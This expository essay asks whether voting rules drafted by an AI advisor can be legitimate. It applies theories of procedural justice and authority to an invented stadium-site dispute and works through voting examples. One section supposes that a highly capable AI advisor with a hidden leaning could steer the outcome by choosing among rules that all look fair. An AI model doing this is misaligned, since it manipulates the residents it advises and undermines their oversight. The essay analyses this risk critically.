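# Whether Procedures Proposed by an AI Can Be Legitimate

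## The question and the terms it needs

People who disagree about what is right or worthwhile can often agree on a procedure for deciding. They might vote, draw lots, hand the matter to a panel of residents, or fix the rules before anyone knows who will gain from them. A procedure is legitimate when its outcome is rightfully binding on the people it applies to, including those who lose. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now draft such procedures, and work in philosophy, voting theory and public opinion research bears on whether a procedure gains or loses legitimacy because an AI drafted it.

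Suppose a town owns an abandoned stadium site. Some residents want a nature reserve there, some a bike park, and some cheap housing. Everyone accepts the soil tests and cost estimates, but the residents disagree as much as before. They ask an AI system for a fair way to decide, rather than which use is best, because most of them would reject any answer to that question. The AI recommends that every resident rank the three uses, that a first place earn two points and a second place one, and that the use with the most points win. It also mentions other rules it considered but didn't recommend, including a simple vote for one option and a runoff between the top two. The town follows the advice and the nature reserve loses, though it might have won under one of the other rules. Do its supporters have grounds for complaint, and are those grounds stronger because an AI picked the rule?

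The town is invented, but language models already write voting rules. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) tests some for votes on how to spend public money, and the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes the automated design of voting rules in its chapter on social choice. People also ask chatbots for help deciding how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Georgia voter, Chris Johnson, who asked ChatGPT which primary candidate was the most libertarian. The chatbot did not name one at first, but did after he told it to use the candidates' voting history. Unlike Johnson, who wanted help with his own decision, the town wants a procedure that will bind people who disagree with one another.

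### Disputes about values and disputes about facts

A value dispute is a disagreement that would remain if all parties accepted the same facts. In 1944, the American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson made much the same distinction between disagreement in belief, which concerns how things are, and disagreement in attitude, which concerns what to favour or oppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives two of his examples. In the first, two people want to dine together, but one wants a restaurant with music and the other wants a quiet one. In the second, a mother does not want her son to play football because it is dangerous, and the son agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway. More information about restaurants or injuries would not resolve either disagreement.

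Most real disputes involve disagreement about both facts and aims. In Stevenson's wage dispute, the union and the company disagree about how far the cost of living has risen and how much the firm could pay and still make a profit. They also disagree about whether wages should go up. If they settled every factual point and their aims still diverged, the ethical issue would still be open. They could also agree on a wage while some of the facts stayed in doubt, because neither side's attitude depended on those facts any longer.

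An advisor that supplies better information may shrink a dispute a good deal before anyone needs a procedure. People also misjudge what kind of dispute they are in. Someone who thinks a fact is obvious, and meets an opponent who denies it, may conclude that the opponent has different values when they both want the same thing. The disagreements that remain, over values, are harder to resolve. A group that votes on a factual question can, at least in principle, find out later whether it was right, and judge its procedure by its record. When the choice is between a nature reserve and a bike park, there is no such record that both sides would accept, so the legitimacy of the result depends more on the procedure itself.

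Stevenson also held that moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes, which many philosophers reject. On the rival view, as Tersman (2022) describes it, if Jane thinks that eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it, their beliefs cannot both be true, just as if they disagreed about the age of the Earth. On that view there may be moral facts, and two people who knew all of them would have nothing left to dispute. The definition of a value dispute can stay neutral between these views if "the same facts" means only the non-moral facts.

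A procedure is also still needed. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers someone who is confident of having found the one true moral theory and wants to build it into AI systems. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he argues that this person could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone, because people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value. Building the theory in anyway would mean imposing it. Gabriel therefore stops looking for true principles and looks for a fair way to choose principles.

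Some people are more hopeful about agreement. *Aligned to whom?*, from If Anyone Builds It, outlines a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would look for what people would agree on if they knew more and were more the kind of people they wish to be. If they agreed completely, few value disputes would be left to settle. If they disagreed even on fundamentals, the AI would look for shared higher-level principles to rely on instead, which is close to asking an AI for a procedure.

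### Four families of procedure

A procedure is a rule or process that turns the parties' views or claims into one decision. Most procedures an advisor might suggest fall into four families.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* formally defines a voting method as a function that assigns a group decision to each possible profile, which is a list of the ballots that all the voters submit. If the ballots are rankings, the list is called a preference profile. Friends who pick a restaurant by a show of hands are using plurality rule, in which each person names one option and the option with the most votes wins. The points system in the invented town is the Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda introduced in 1770. Different methods can produce different winners from the same rankings, and according to the encyclopedia, no single method is best in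 all situations.

A lottery leaves the outcome to chance, as when two children toss a coin for the front seat. Nobody has to agree on who deserves the seat, and a fair coin gives each child an equal chance of getting it. But a plain lottery does not account for how many people want each option, or how badly they want it.

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot deliberate and make the decision. Choosing decision-makers this way is called sortition, and the trial jury is its most familiar form. Fort Collins, Colorado, used an assembly to consider the future of a stadium site. Voters had rezoned the land in 2021 for uses as different as recreation, natural areas and wildlife rescue, which left much to debate, according to New America's *The People's Plan for Hughes* (2025). Invitations went to 15,000 randomly selected households, according to the city's *Engaging the Community on the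 Future of Hughes*, and the resulting assembly had 20 members. They deliberated in person for 30 hours in April and May 2025 and then wrote their recommendations, which are set out in the city's *Hughes Civic Assembly* (2025).

Veil-of-ignorance designs make people choose principles without knowing which position they will occupy. Flatmates do this when they set the rent for each bedroom before drawing lots for the rooms. In Rawls's thought experiment, the parties know neither their place in society nor their own moral beliefs. A laboratory experiment can reproduce only part of this ignorance. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer with 34 groups of five students. Each student first practised alone, choosing a principle for distributing income and then learning their income class, one of five, from a random draw. Each group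 then had to agree unanimously on one principle without seeing the distributions at stake in advance. The students could not tailor the principle to their own income class, but they kept the moral convictions that divide people in a value dispute.

Real procedures often combine several of these. Fort Collins chose the assembly's members by lot, used deliberation to produce the recommendations, and held a public ballot to approve them. An advisor that recommends "an assembly" or "a vote" therefore still has to specify many details, such as who may take part and which options people can choose between.

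### Proposing, adopting and running

Three roles are easy to confuse. Proposing a procedure means drafting it, adopting it means giving it binding force, and running it means operating it once it is in force. In the town's case, an advisor is an AI that only proposes a procedure and does not adopt it or decide the dispute.

Fort Collins divided the work in the same way, although its residents drafted a plan for land. The 20 assembly members proposed the plan. The City of Fort Collins' *Foothills Multi-Use Site* records that voters adopted it on 4 November 2025, and city staff have been working out the details since April 2026. The members had no power to bind anybody, so their proposals would have remained recommendations if the ballot measure had failed.

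AI systems also run procedures. A document from Tennessee Tech, a university, contains ChatGPT's count of ranked ballots on ten proposals. ChatGPT eliminated the least popular proposals, passed their votes to the next choice on each ballot, and reported that Proposal 3 had won. Running a procedure can involve a little drafting, because whoever runs it sometimes has to fill a gap in it. In the first round, for example, ChatGPT removed three proposals together, one with no first choices and two with one each. Removing them one at a time can produce a different count, because a vote for one of the three may pass to another.

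The question is whether residents' freedom to reject an AI's proposal makes the proposal's origin irrelevant to its legitimacy. An AI that decided the land dispute itself, or whose rule took effect without anyone's assent, would face the familiar objection that an unaccountable power was ruling the town. An AI that only proposes a rule seems much less objectionable, because the residents can turn it down.

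### Two senses of legitimacy

"Legitimate" can describe a procedure or what people think of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive use to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe that it is. In the normative use, a regime has to meet a standard to be legitimate, and an authority that everyone obeys may still lack the right to rule. A procedure has normative legitimacy if it has the right to settle the matter for those it binds, and perceived legitimacy if people believe that it does. Both terms apply to towns as well as states, since the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* counts local municipalities among the bodies that have to meet the standard.

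Surveys and experiments can measure only perceived legitimacy. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports an experiment in which 181 people encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. An AI interviewer had collected personal experiences of the policy topics, and an interactive display showed those experiences next to the predicted support for each policy. Using the display raised perceived legitimacy. The experiment also bears on losers' consent, which means that people who wanted a different decision accept the actual one as fair. The participants' ratings cannot establish whether the decisions had any more right to bind them, because a persuasive presentation can produce consent to a bad procedure and people can resent a good one.

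The two senses are partly connected. The political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs. On this view, those beliefs are part of the standard, but a poll alone cannot establish legitimacy. If he is right, evidence about what a community thinks of AI authorship has some normative weight, though how much depends on what its members believe a procedure must be like.

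Legitimacy also differs from justice, at least for Rawls, who held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust. On this view, the supporters of the nature reserve can think the town chose badly and still accept that the choice was the town's to make.

### Two opposing intuitions

On one view, the AI's role is irrelevant because a fair rule is fair whoever thought of it. The Borda count, for example, gives the same points for the same ranking whoever fills in the ballot. According to Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, Borda was unhappy with how the French Academy elected its members and blamed the plurality vote. Yet nobody thinks a town must investigate his motives before it may use his method. If the origin of the rule does not matter in Borda's case, it is hard to see why it should matter when the author is a language model. Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, under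 which a fair procedure makes its outcome fair where no other standard exists, seems to support this view.

The opposing intuition is that whoever chooses the rule may choose the result. Saari gives a case with 11 voters in which any of three candidates can win, depending on the rule, and Plus Magazine explains how to make a favourite win by arranging the order of head-to-head contests. To manipulate the result deliberately, the chooser needs a preferred outcome and a fair idea of how people will vote. An AI that has spent a week answering the residents' questions about the stadium site may well have a fair idea of how they will vote, but it is harder to tell from outside whether it has anything like a preferred outcome.

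Both intuitions can be true, because the first is about a rule's qualities and the second is about choosing one rule from several. If exactly one rule were fair, choosing it would give the advisor no room to favour anybody. But serious theorists still disagree about the best voting method, so an advisor with a leaning could find a respectable argument for whichever rule suits it. The textbook version of the problem sets this difficulty aside. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on voting, the reader plays a social planner who has to find the right winner for 21 voters and has no personal interest in the outcome. An AI advisor may have such an interest.

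The choice of a procedure can be contentious even when people make it without an AI. In March 2025 the council of Park City, Utah, voted to use ranked-choice voting in that year's election, but in April it reversed the decision and went back to plurality voting. KPCW (2025), the local radio station, reported personal attacks during the debate. One councilmember said that he did not see the issue as political at all and only wanted the fairest representation of the electorate. People who hope to avoid an argument about values by agreeing on a procedure may end up arguing about the procedure.

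### An advisor that nobody can check

The disagreement is sharper if the advisor is so much more capable than anyone in the town that nobody can fully check its reasons. Gabriel lists evaluating agents far more capable than humans among the technical problems of aligning AI with human values, and in the town it is also a political problem.

The residents can still check the rule, since adding up Borda points is simple arithmetic and a mathematician can prove what the method guarantees. But they can't check why the advisor preferred this rule to others that would have passed the same tests. The advisor may have foreseen which losers would stay bitter for years, or how the decision would affect later disputes. Even if it explains this truthfully, the explanation may be too long and complex for anyone to follow. The residents can then trust the explanation, or ignore it and judge the rule on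 its face. If they ignore it, a biased advisor can still favor an outcome by choosing among the rules that look fair.

Towns that hire human consultants face a mild form of this problem, but they can get a second opinion. A second AI of equal ability would help only to the extent that it did not share the first one's leanings. The advisor may also have no leanings, and its rule may be better than anything the residents would have devised. Rejecting the rule would then leave them worse off, and they could not tell by how much. A resident who has never heard of the Borda count is already in a similar position with an ordinary chatbot, except that she can ask someone who has.

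## What theories of legitimacy require of a procedure, and whether they ask who wrote it

Whether the supporters of the nature reserve have a complaint depends on what makes a procedure legitimately binding on the people who lose under it, and political philosophers disagree about that. Most of them wrote with human authors in mind, so it takes some work to apply their conditions to a rule from an AI.

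### Three kinds of procedural justice

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, sorted procedures by how they relate to a right result. In his first example, people are sharing a cake, everyone agrees that equal slices are fair, and the person who cuts must take the last slice. She will cut equally, since somebody else would take any bigger slice. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice, because people can say what a fair division is before the cake is cut, and the procedure is sure to produce it. A teaching slide, *Rawls on procedures*, uses a good scale instead, which works even if the cutter doesn't care how much she gets.

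A criminal trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime. But no rules of evidence can guarantee that result, and a court that follows every rule can still jail an innocent person.

In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard of a right result. Rawls's example is gambling. Suppose three friends with $20 each make a series of bets and finish with $45, $15 and nothing. Nobody can tell from the amounts whether that distribution is fair. It is fair if the bets were fair, by which Rawls meant that each bet had an expected gain of zero, the players entered it voluntarily and nobody cheated. The friends must also have actually made the bets. Someone who simply redistributed their money in those amounts could not justify this by pointing out that fair bets might have ended the same way.

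The stadium dispute looks like the gambling case, because the residents share no standard for ranking a reserve above a bike park. But Rawls put lawmaking in the same category as the trial, because he thought any workable political procedure could produce unjust laws. These views are compatible if justice rules out some results and leaves the rest open. A vote to bar one religious group from the new housing would be unjust however carefully the town counted the ballots. A reserve and a bike park are probably equally just, so a fair procedure can settle the choice between them.

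### The argument that authorship is irrelevant

Pure procedural justice suggests an argument that the town need not care where its rule came from:

1. Where no independent standard of a right outcome exists, a procedure has the right to settle the matter exactly when it is fair and people follow it properly.
2. Whether a procedure is fair depends only on what its text tells people to do.
3. The same text tells people to do the same things, whoever wrote it.
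4. So a rule from an AI is just as fair as the same rule from a human being.
5. So the author makes no difference to the rule's right to settle the matter.

The third premise is hard to deny, except where the text has gaps. If a rule doesn't cover ties, for example, people may try to work out what its author intended, and it is unclear what intention would mean if the author is a language model.

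The second premise is weaker. Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about which film to watch. Ann suggests that she choose if the next bus is a number 7, and that Ben choose if it is a number 12. The two lines run equally often, so the wording favours neither person. But Ann has read the timetable and knows that a number 7 is due next. If neither had known the timetable, the same wording would have made a fair gamble. Fairness can therefore depend on what the proposer knew, which is not part of the text.

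A defender of the argument can add the parties' knowledge to the second premise. The author's identity still doesn't matter, since the trick would be just as unfair if a machine played it. But the residents now have a reason to ask what the author knew and wanted, which are the main things they would want to find out about an AI.

A similar concern is central to Rawls's theory, in which people reach a fair agreement behind the veil of ignorance because "no one is able to design principles to favor his particular condition". The principles get their standing from the situation of the people who choose them, but Rawls described that situation as purely hypothetical. A principle passes if free and equal people would accept it in that situation, whoever actually wrote it. An AI could therefore write a principle that meets this test, just as a philosopher could.

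Even if the argument works for each rule separately, it doesn't determine which rule the town should use. Steven Klein points out that procedural fairness, in the sense of giving everyone the same chance of influencing the outcome, is compatible with majority rule, with a supermajority requirement, and with letting one randomly selected person decide. Suppose 60 residents want the bike park and 40 want the reserve. Under majority rule, the town gets the bike park. If any new use needs two-thirds support, the derelict stadium stays. If the town draws one name and does what that person wants, the reserve has a 40 per cent chance. The residents could choose among the fair rules by lot, but someone would still have to decide which rules to include.

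Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give a reason to doubt the first premise. They argue that fairness and competence concern how someone uses power, while legitimacy concerns why that person is entitled to it. In their example, you are an excellent investor and your friend is an impulsive spender. You would manage his money fairly and well, but that doesn't entitle you to manage it. They think writers on automated decision systems often treat a system's fairness or accuracy as enough to make its power legitimate.

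The town's advisor arguably manages nothing. A friend who suggests a savings plan needs no entitlement, because the other person can ignore the suggestion. But Stone and Mittelstadt apply their requirement to the designers of systems as well as to the people who use them. In one of their cases, Northpointe's COMPAS algorithm supplies risk assessments for decisions about pretrial detention, which gave the firm influence over those decisions that the state had previously held. Defendants could not refuse the algorithm, whereas the residents can reject a voting rule, so the comparison holds only to the extent that the residents' approval is a formality.

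### Judging a procedure by its results

Some philosophers hold that a procedure's right to bind people comes from its results. Richard Arneson, who defended a purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy in 2003, holds that people have a right to political power only to the extent that giving it to them leads to the best consequences overall. On this account, who wrote a voting rule matters only as evidence of how well the rule will work. If an AI's rules had worked well in forty towns, residents of another town would have some reason to expect a rule it wrote for them to work too.

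An instrumentalist needs some results to be better than others, whether or not the residents agree on which. The residents' position is harder because they have to act without that agreement. They might still agree on part of a standard, such as whether the same people lose every time or whether the losers keep voting, and they could judge an AI's rule by that.

The instrumental account also allows the AI to do much more than propose a procedure. If the AI would choose land uses better than any vote could, it would have the better claim to choose them. Stone and Mittelstadt use the investor example to make that conclusion look wrong. An instrumentalist can answer that the friend's savings are his own affair, while somebody has to decide what happens to shared land. That is a fair reply to the example, but it doesn't explain why the residents should have no complaint when a competent outsider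 decides without giving them a say.

Joseph Raz's service conception, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), also bases authority on results, but on results for the person who obeys. A party normally has authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by deciding for herself. Raz's model is an arbitrator, who weighs the reasons that apply to the two sides. Her decision then replaces those reasons, so neither side may reopen the matter because it thinks she weighed them badly.

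That test doesn't require the authority to be human or elected, and a very capable AI might pass it more easily than a town council. But Raz later added the condition that authority extends only to matters on which getting things right is more important than deciding for oneself. Many people, for example, would choose their own spouse even if they knew a matchmaker who would choose better. Raz's formula doesn't resolve whether it is also more important for a town to decide for itself how to settle its arguments, which is itself a dispute about values.

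Raz also argued, in a 1985 essay on law and authority, that a directive can bind people only if it is, or is at least presented as, someone's view of how they should behave. Of these accounts, his comes closest to setting an explicit condition on origin. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have views, and if they don't, a model's output may not qualify. A rule that the council adopts does qualify, because the council presents it as its own. Raz's condition therefore concerns who issues the rule, and the council can get its draft from anywhere. Residents also gain a reason to follow the rule once it is in force, since the town could settle nothing if half of them used one rule and half used another.

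### Equal standing and acceptable reasons

Thomas Christiano bases the authority of democracy on equality. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he starts from the fact that people disagree about justice and that each person's judgment tends to lean towards her own interests and experience. He argues that people must therefore be able to see that they are treated as equals, which an equal say in collective decisions allows them to do. It isn't enough that those in charge believe they are treating people as equals. On this view, a resident who defies a decision because she thinks the majority foolish puts her own judgment above everyone else's.

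Christiano's account requires that the residents have an equal say in adopting a rule and that the rule treat them equally in a way they can see. It sets no condition on who drafts the rule. A Borda count with identical ballots meets these requirements, but a rule that gave extra weight to residents whom the AI considered well informed would not, even if the AI was right about them.

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Christiano proposed that citizens choose the aims of their society and leave the means to politicians and experts. Choosing a voting rule partly settles the aims, although advice on it looks like expertise about means. The Borda count can favour an option that nearly everyone ranks second, while plurality voting favours one with many first places. Residents who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether broad acceptability matters more than strong support. Under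 Christiano's division of labour, that question is theirs to answer, so an advisor that answers it without telling them has taken over part of their role.

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that fairness alone can't explain the authority of democracy, because if it could, a society might as well decide by tossing a coin. He requires a procedure to do better than chance at reaching good decisions and to have a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view, meaning roughly all the reasonable ones. The second requirement keeps him from giving power to whoever decides best, since being right about what to do doesn't by itself give a person authority over others.

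Estlund uses this requirement against rule by the educated. Even if educated people judge political questions better on average, a reasonable person could object that they may share an unidentified bias that could cancel out the benefits of their education. The objector doesn't have to prove that the bias exists. The same objection seems to apply, with at least as much force, to an AI whose leanings nobody can fully test.

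How far this objection counts against an AI's proposal depends on how the town justifies adopting it. The town might say that the Borda count takes account of full rankings and gives equal ballots equal weight, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the advisor is wise. But if the town says that a wiser mind picked this rule from several that looked equally fair, a qualified person may reject the justification. The second kind of justification is more tempting when the advisor is far more capable than the residents, because the advisor's real reasons may be too complex for them to follow.

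Theories of public justification, or public reason, have a similar structure. On Stone and Mittelstadt's account of Rawls's later work, power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. The reasons for it must come from beliefs citizens share, such as common sense and uncontroversial science, and cannot depend on one person's religion or philosophy. The theorems of voting theory would pass this test whoever proved them, but "the AI recommends it" would pass only if relying on the AI were itself uncontroversial.

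Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that public reasons can settle detailed questions. With a tool that predicts reoffending, for example, somebody has to choose between locking up more people who would have done no harm and releasing more who will reoffend. Reasonable people disagree about the balance, and their shared premises don't settle it. The choice between the Borda count and a runoff is probably similar. Public reason would rule out ignoring women's ballots, but it would leave the town with several respectable rules and no agreed reason to pick one. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives people equal influence over a decision even when they can't agree on the reasons for it.

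### Lazar on authority and publicity

The philosopher Seth Lazar wrote about computational systems directly, so his account needs less adapting. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defines power as one-way control over other people's prospects, options or attitudes. He holds that anyone with such power must use it for the right ends (substantive justification), in the right way (procedural legitimacy), and with the right to do so (proper authority). In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that algorithmic power can meet all three standards.

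Procedural legitimacy requires limits on power at each stage. Before power holders act, the community limits them to a defined area and the minimum power their task needs. While they act, they must follow clear rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let anyone facing an adverse decision see the evidence and answer it. Afterwards, people must be able to challenge the decision and, in the end, replace those who made it. An AI's voting rule can meet the requirements of clarity and consistency on its own, but the town has to meet the others, for instance by setting up a way to dispute a count.

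The question of who wrote a procedure arises under proper authority. Lazar thinks the right to exercise governing power comes from democratic authorisation, and he wants an audit trail that leads from each decision back to the people. The trail has to show who authorised the decision-maker, but it need not show who thought of the wording. A council that adopts an AI's text by public vote leaves such a trail, while an official who pastes the text into the town's regulations without telling anyone does not.

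Lazar adds a publicity requirement, under which any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to determine that those in power govern legitimately and with proper authority. To show why, he imagines a town that deputises 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. She really is a constable, but neither of you can prove it. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority and failed, because it acted in secret.

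If an AI that nobody understands proposed a rule as simple as the Borda count, the rule would meet the publicity requirement, but the choice of that rule might not. Lazar does not ask for a detailed account of a model's inner workings, and he notes that officials can explain a decision without an analysis of their private motives. They state the procedure they followed, the evidence they used and the rationale they gave. The town can demand the same information from its AI advisor.

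Lazar wants the value judgments in a system's design to be out in the open. This is easier with a voting rule than with most software, because residents can work out from the arithmetic that the Borda count rewards second places, whether or not the advisor mentions it. Lazar also asks whether a designer chose arbitrarily among equally good models when the choice would have changed what happened to particular people. The town can ask the same about voting rules, and a mathematician with no access to the AI could help answer it.

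The residents may still not know why the advisor preferred this rule to its rivals. How much that matters depends on who chose the rule. Lazar defines governing as settling on, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. If the residents compare several rules and vote for one, they have settled on it, and the advisor's reasons matter no more than a consultant's would. If the advisor offers a single rule and the council approves it without scrutiny, the advisor has in practice settled on the rule, and power is being exercised for reasons the residents may not know.

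One objection to Lazar is that people sensibly accept things they can't explain. A patient would take an effective drug that no one understands over a weaker one that doctors do. Lazar answers that medicine has three safeguards that governing often lacks. Trials can measure whether the drug works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. Disputes about values largely lack the first safeguard. When an AI proposes the procedure, the other two depend on the AI and the company behind it.

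Lazar also imagines someone who bases every decision on an astrologer's pronouncements and, by luck, does well. Lazar thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Similarly, a town that adopted the Borda count only because the AI said so would be less self-determining than one that adopted it to reward broadly acceptable options, even if the AI had given the second town the idea. Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Jürgen Habermas go further than Lazar by connecting self-government with people's authorship of their own laws.

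### Does the case for voting count against AI-designed rules?

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, ask why a sophisticated AI shouldn't replace voting altogether. They argue from informed consent. They can't object that the AI would misread an existing collective will, because they agree that no procedure reveals one. But people can consent only to rules they understand, so the rules for transferring power must be evident to everyone, and everyone must know that they are. Voting, however crude, meets this standard. It makes people's equality "concrete" and "transparent", because each person fills in one ballot and decides how it represents her preferences. An AI that read the residents' comments and inferred what they wanted would assign weights in ways nobody could inspect.

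This argues against replacing the ballot with an AI, but it mostly doesn't apply to a ballot that an AI designed. Under the Borda count, each resident still ranks the options herself and knows how many points each place earns. Lazar and Manuali (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. A voting rule gives a losing voter a reason to accept defeat, because she can see the function that turned everyone's preferences into the outcome and check the result. When a language model writes a consensus statement instead, she can't reproduce the step that went against her or rule out tampering. By this distinction, a rule that an AI drafted counts as a voting rule if a clerk can apply it.

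The requirement of evident rules does exclude some designs. An AI might propose a formula with forty terms that performs better than the Borda count on every formal test. Experts could verify it, but most residents could not see that it treated them equally. Human designers are tempted by such formulas, though an AI can produce them much more easily. On Revel and Pénigaud's argument, simplicity is part of what makes a rule legitimate, so an advisor that ignores it may recommend rules that a town has good reason to refuse.

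They also object that language models can't answer for what they do. An official can lose her post, and she is supposed to care about the principles she applies. A model can generate a plausible justification for almost anything without being committed to it. This objection has less force when a model only proposes a rule, because the people who adopt the rule can answer for it and repeal it.

They also argue that authorisation would become unconditional if a superintelligent agent were to "shape or influence political decisions", because nobody would be qualified to resist its judgment. Deference to a legitimate authority would then become blind deference. This argument also covers an agent that only proposes voting rules, since its proposals influence political decisions, so the residents' formal right to reject them may not be enough.

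Residents who can't fault the advisor's reasoning can still vote the rule down because they prefer a simpler one or want to choose for themselves. The argument therefore doesn't show that people who can't refute a judgment are unable to resist it. On Estlund's account, they don't owe obedience to someone just because she is right. But people may stop using their freedom to refuse if the advisor has been right every time they could check, and the danger then resembles domination by a more capable party. The table compares the accounts on the assumption that the residents can still refuse.

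| Account | What makes a procedure binding | Condition on origin | Verdict on an AI-proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure procedural justice | It is fair and people follow it properly | None on the drafter; people must enter it under fair conditions | Binding if fair, but no guidance on which fair rule to use |
| Instrumental accounts | It gives better results than the alternatives | None; the author's record is evidence | Binding if it works best; the AI might even have a claim to decide |
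| Service conception (Raz) | People act better on their own reasons by following it | It must be, or come to people as, someone's view | Can bind as the adopter's rule |
| Democratic equality (Christiano) | People have an equal say and can see that they do | Equal say in adopting it | Acceptable if residents settle the value question in the choice of rule |
| Qualified acceptability (Estlund) | It beats chance, and all qualified points of view can accept its justification | None on the drafter | Acceptable on its merits, but not on the advisor's word |
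| Public justification | Its basis rests on reasons that citizens share | None | Acceptable, though often no better supported than its rivals |
| Authority and publicity | Authorised people use limited power, and the public can verify it | A traceable act of authorisation | Acceptable if the adopters really choose it and the public can see what it favours |

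## How the choice of procedure and its settings decides the outcome

Several of the theories in the table allow the town to accept an AI's rule on its merits but don't help it choose between rules with equal merits. This matters because fair rules can produce very different winners, as an example from mathematics teaching shows.

### Five rules, five winners

Suppose 55 residents rank five uses for the stadium site: a nature reserve (A), a bike park (B), cheap housing (C), playing fields (D) and a community garden (E). Their ballots fall into six groups.

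| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | A | D | E | C | B |
| 12 | B | E | D | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 9 | D | C | E | B | A |
| 4 | E | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | E | C | D | B | A |

The land uses are fictional, but the numbers come from Joseph Malkevitch, a mathematician at York College in New York. In *Making Voting Equitable* (2022), he counted these ballots under five rules and got five different winners. He has taught with an example of this size since at least 1999, when he asked students to pick a winner from 55 ballots on five choices on a class page titled *Who Should Win This Election*.

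Plurality voting counts only first places. The reserve gets 18, the bike park 12, housing 10, the playing fields 9 and the garden 6. The reserve wins with about a third of the vote, although the other 37 residents all rank it last.

A runoff keeps the two options with the most first-place votes, here the reserve and the bike park, and compares them on every ballot. Everyone except the reserve's 18 supporters prefers the bike park, which wins 37 to 18.

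Successive elimination, called ranked-choice voting in American cities, repeatedly drops the last-placed option and passes its ballots to the voters' next choices. The garden has the fewest first places, so it is eliminated first, and four of its six ballots pass to the bike park and two to housing. The playing fields are now last with 9 ballots, which all pass to housing and raise it to 21. The bike park is then last with 16. Its ballots also pass to housing, which beats the reserve by 37 to 18.

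Under the Borda count with five options, a first place earns four points, a second place three, and so on down to zero. The playing fields get (18 × 3) + (12 × 2) + (10 × 1) + (9 × 4) + (4 × 2) + (2 × 2) = 136 points. The garden gets (18 × 2) + (12 × 3) + (10 × 2) + (9 × 2) + (4 × 4) + (2 × 4) = 134. Housing gets 107, the bike park 101 and the reserve 72, so the playing fields win by two points.

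The town could also compare every pair of options and look for one that beats all the others. Voting theorists call such an option the Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who proposed the test in the eighteenth century. Here it is the garden, which beats the reserve by 37 to 18, the bike park by 33 to 22, housing by 36 to 19 and the playing fields by 28 to 27. (Malkevitch's handout gives the last score as 37 to 18 by mistake.) If one resident had moved the playing fields above the garden, the playing fields would have won this count as well.

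Some of the losers have better complaints than others. The reserve would have won under plurality, but it loses every head-to-head contest by 37 to 18, so its supporters are asking the town to ignore most of what people wrote on their ballots. The garden's supporters have a stronger complaint if the town uses the Borda count, because a majority prefers the garden to the playing fields. The playing fields still score higher because an option's Borda score equals the total number of votes it gets in all its head-to-head contests, and the playing fields get 43 votes against housing while the garden gets 36.

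*Voting and Elections*, a column from the American Mathematical Society (AMS), presents the same election and notes that each method has an appealing explanation. An advisor could truthfully say that the playing fields have the best average position, that no majority prefers any other use to the garden, or that the reserve is more people's favourite than any other use. There are also many more than five respectable rules. The economists Levin and Nalebuff describe thirteen, two of them adapted from sports rankings, and add a few more in an appendix.

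Three options are enough for voting rules to disagree, as in Saari's case with 11 voters. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) gives another example, in which candidate A leads with 180 first-place votes, B has 170 and C has 130. After C is eliminated, B beats A by 240 to 230, but C would beat either of them head to head.

Even the form of the ballot matters. If each resident had marked a single cross, the town could have counted first choices or held a second vote for a runoff, but it could not have discovered that the garden beats each of the other options.

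### Majority cycles

Many people who meet Condorcet's test find it convincing. Unfortunately, some sets of ballots have no Condorcet winner. Suppose a parks committee has three members and three options:

- Ruth ranks the reserve first, then the bike park, then housing.
- Sam ranks the bike park first, then housing, then the reserve.
- Tom ranks housing first, then the reserve, then the bike park.

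Ruth and Tom prefer the reserve to the bike park, Ruth and Sam prefer the bike park to housing, and Sam and Tom prefer housing to the reserve. The committee's majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although each member's own ranking is consistent.

Committees often make such decisions by voting between two options, then between the winner and the third. If the first vote is between the reserve and the bike park, the reserve wins and then loses to housing. If it is between the bike park and housing, the bike park wins and then loses to the reserve. If it is between housing and the reserve, housing wins and then loses to the bike park. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order determines the result, even if they don't mean to.

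The committee could instead let each member name one option and give Ruth, as chair, the casting vote in a tie. Malkevitch, adapting an example from Robin Farquharson, shows that this extra power can work against her if the members know one another's rankings and vote strategically. Ruth will name the reserve, since she gets it in any tie. Tom names housing. Sam sees that naming the bike park would produce a three-way tie and the reserve, his last choice, would win, so he names housing too. Housing, Ruth's last choice, wins.

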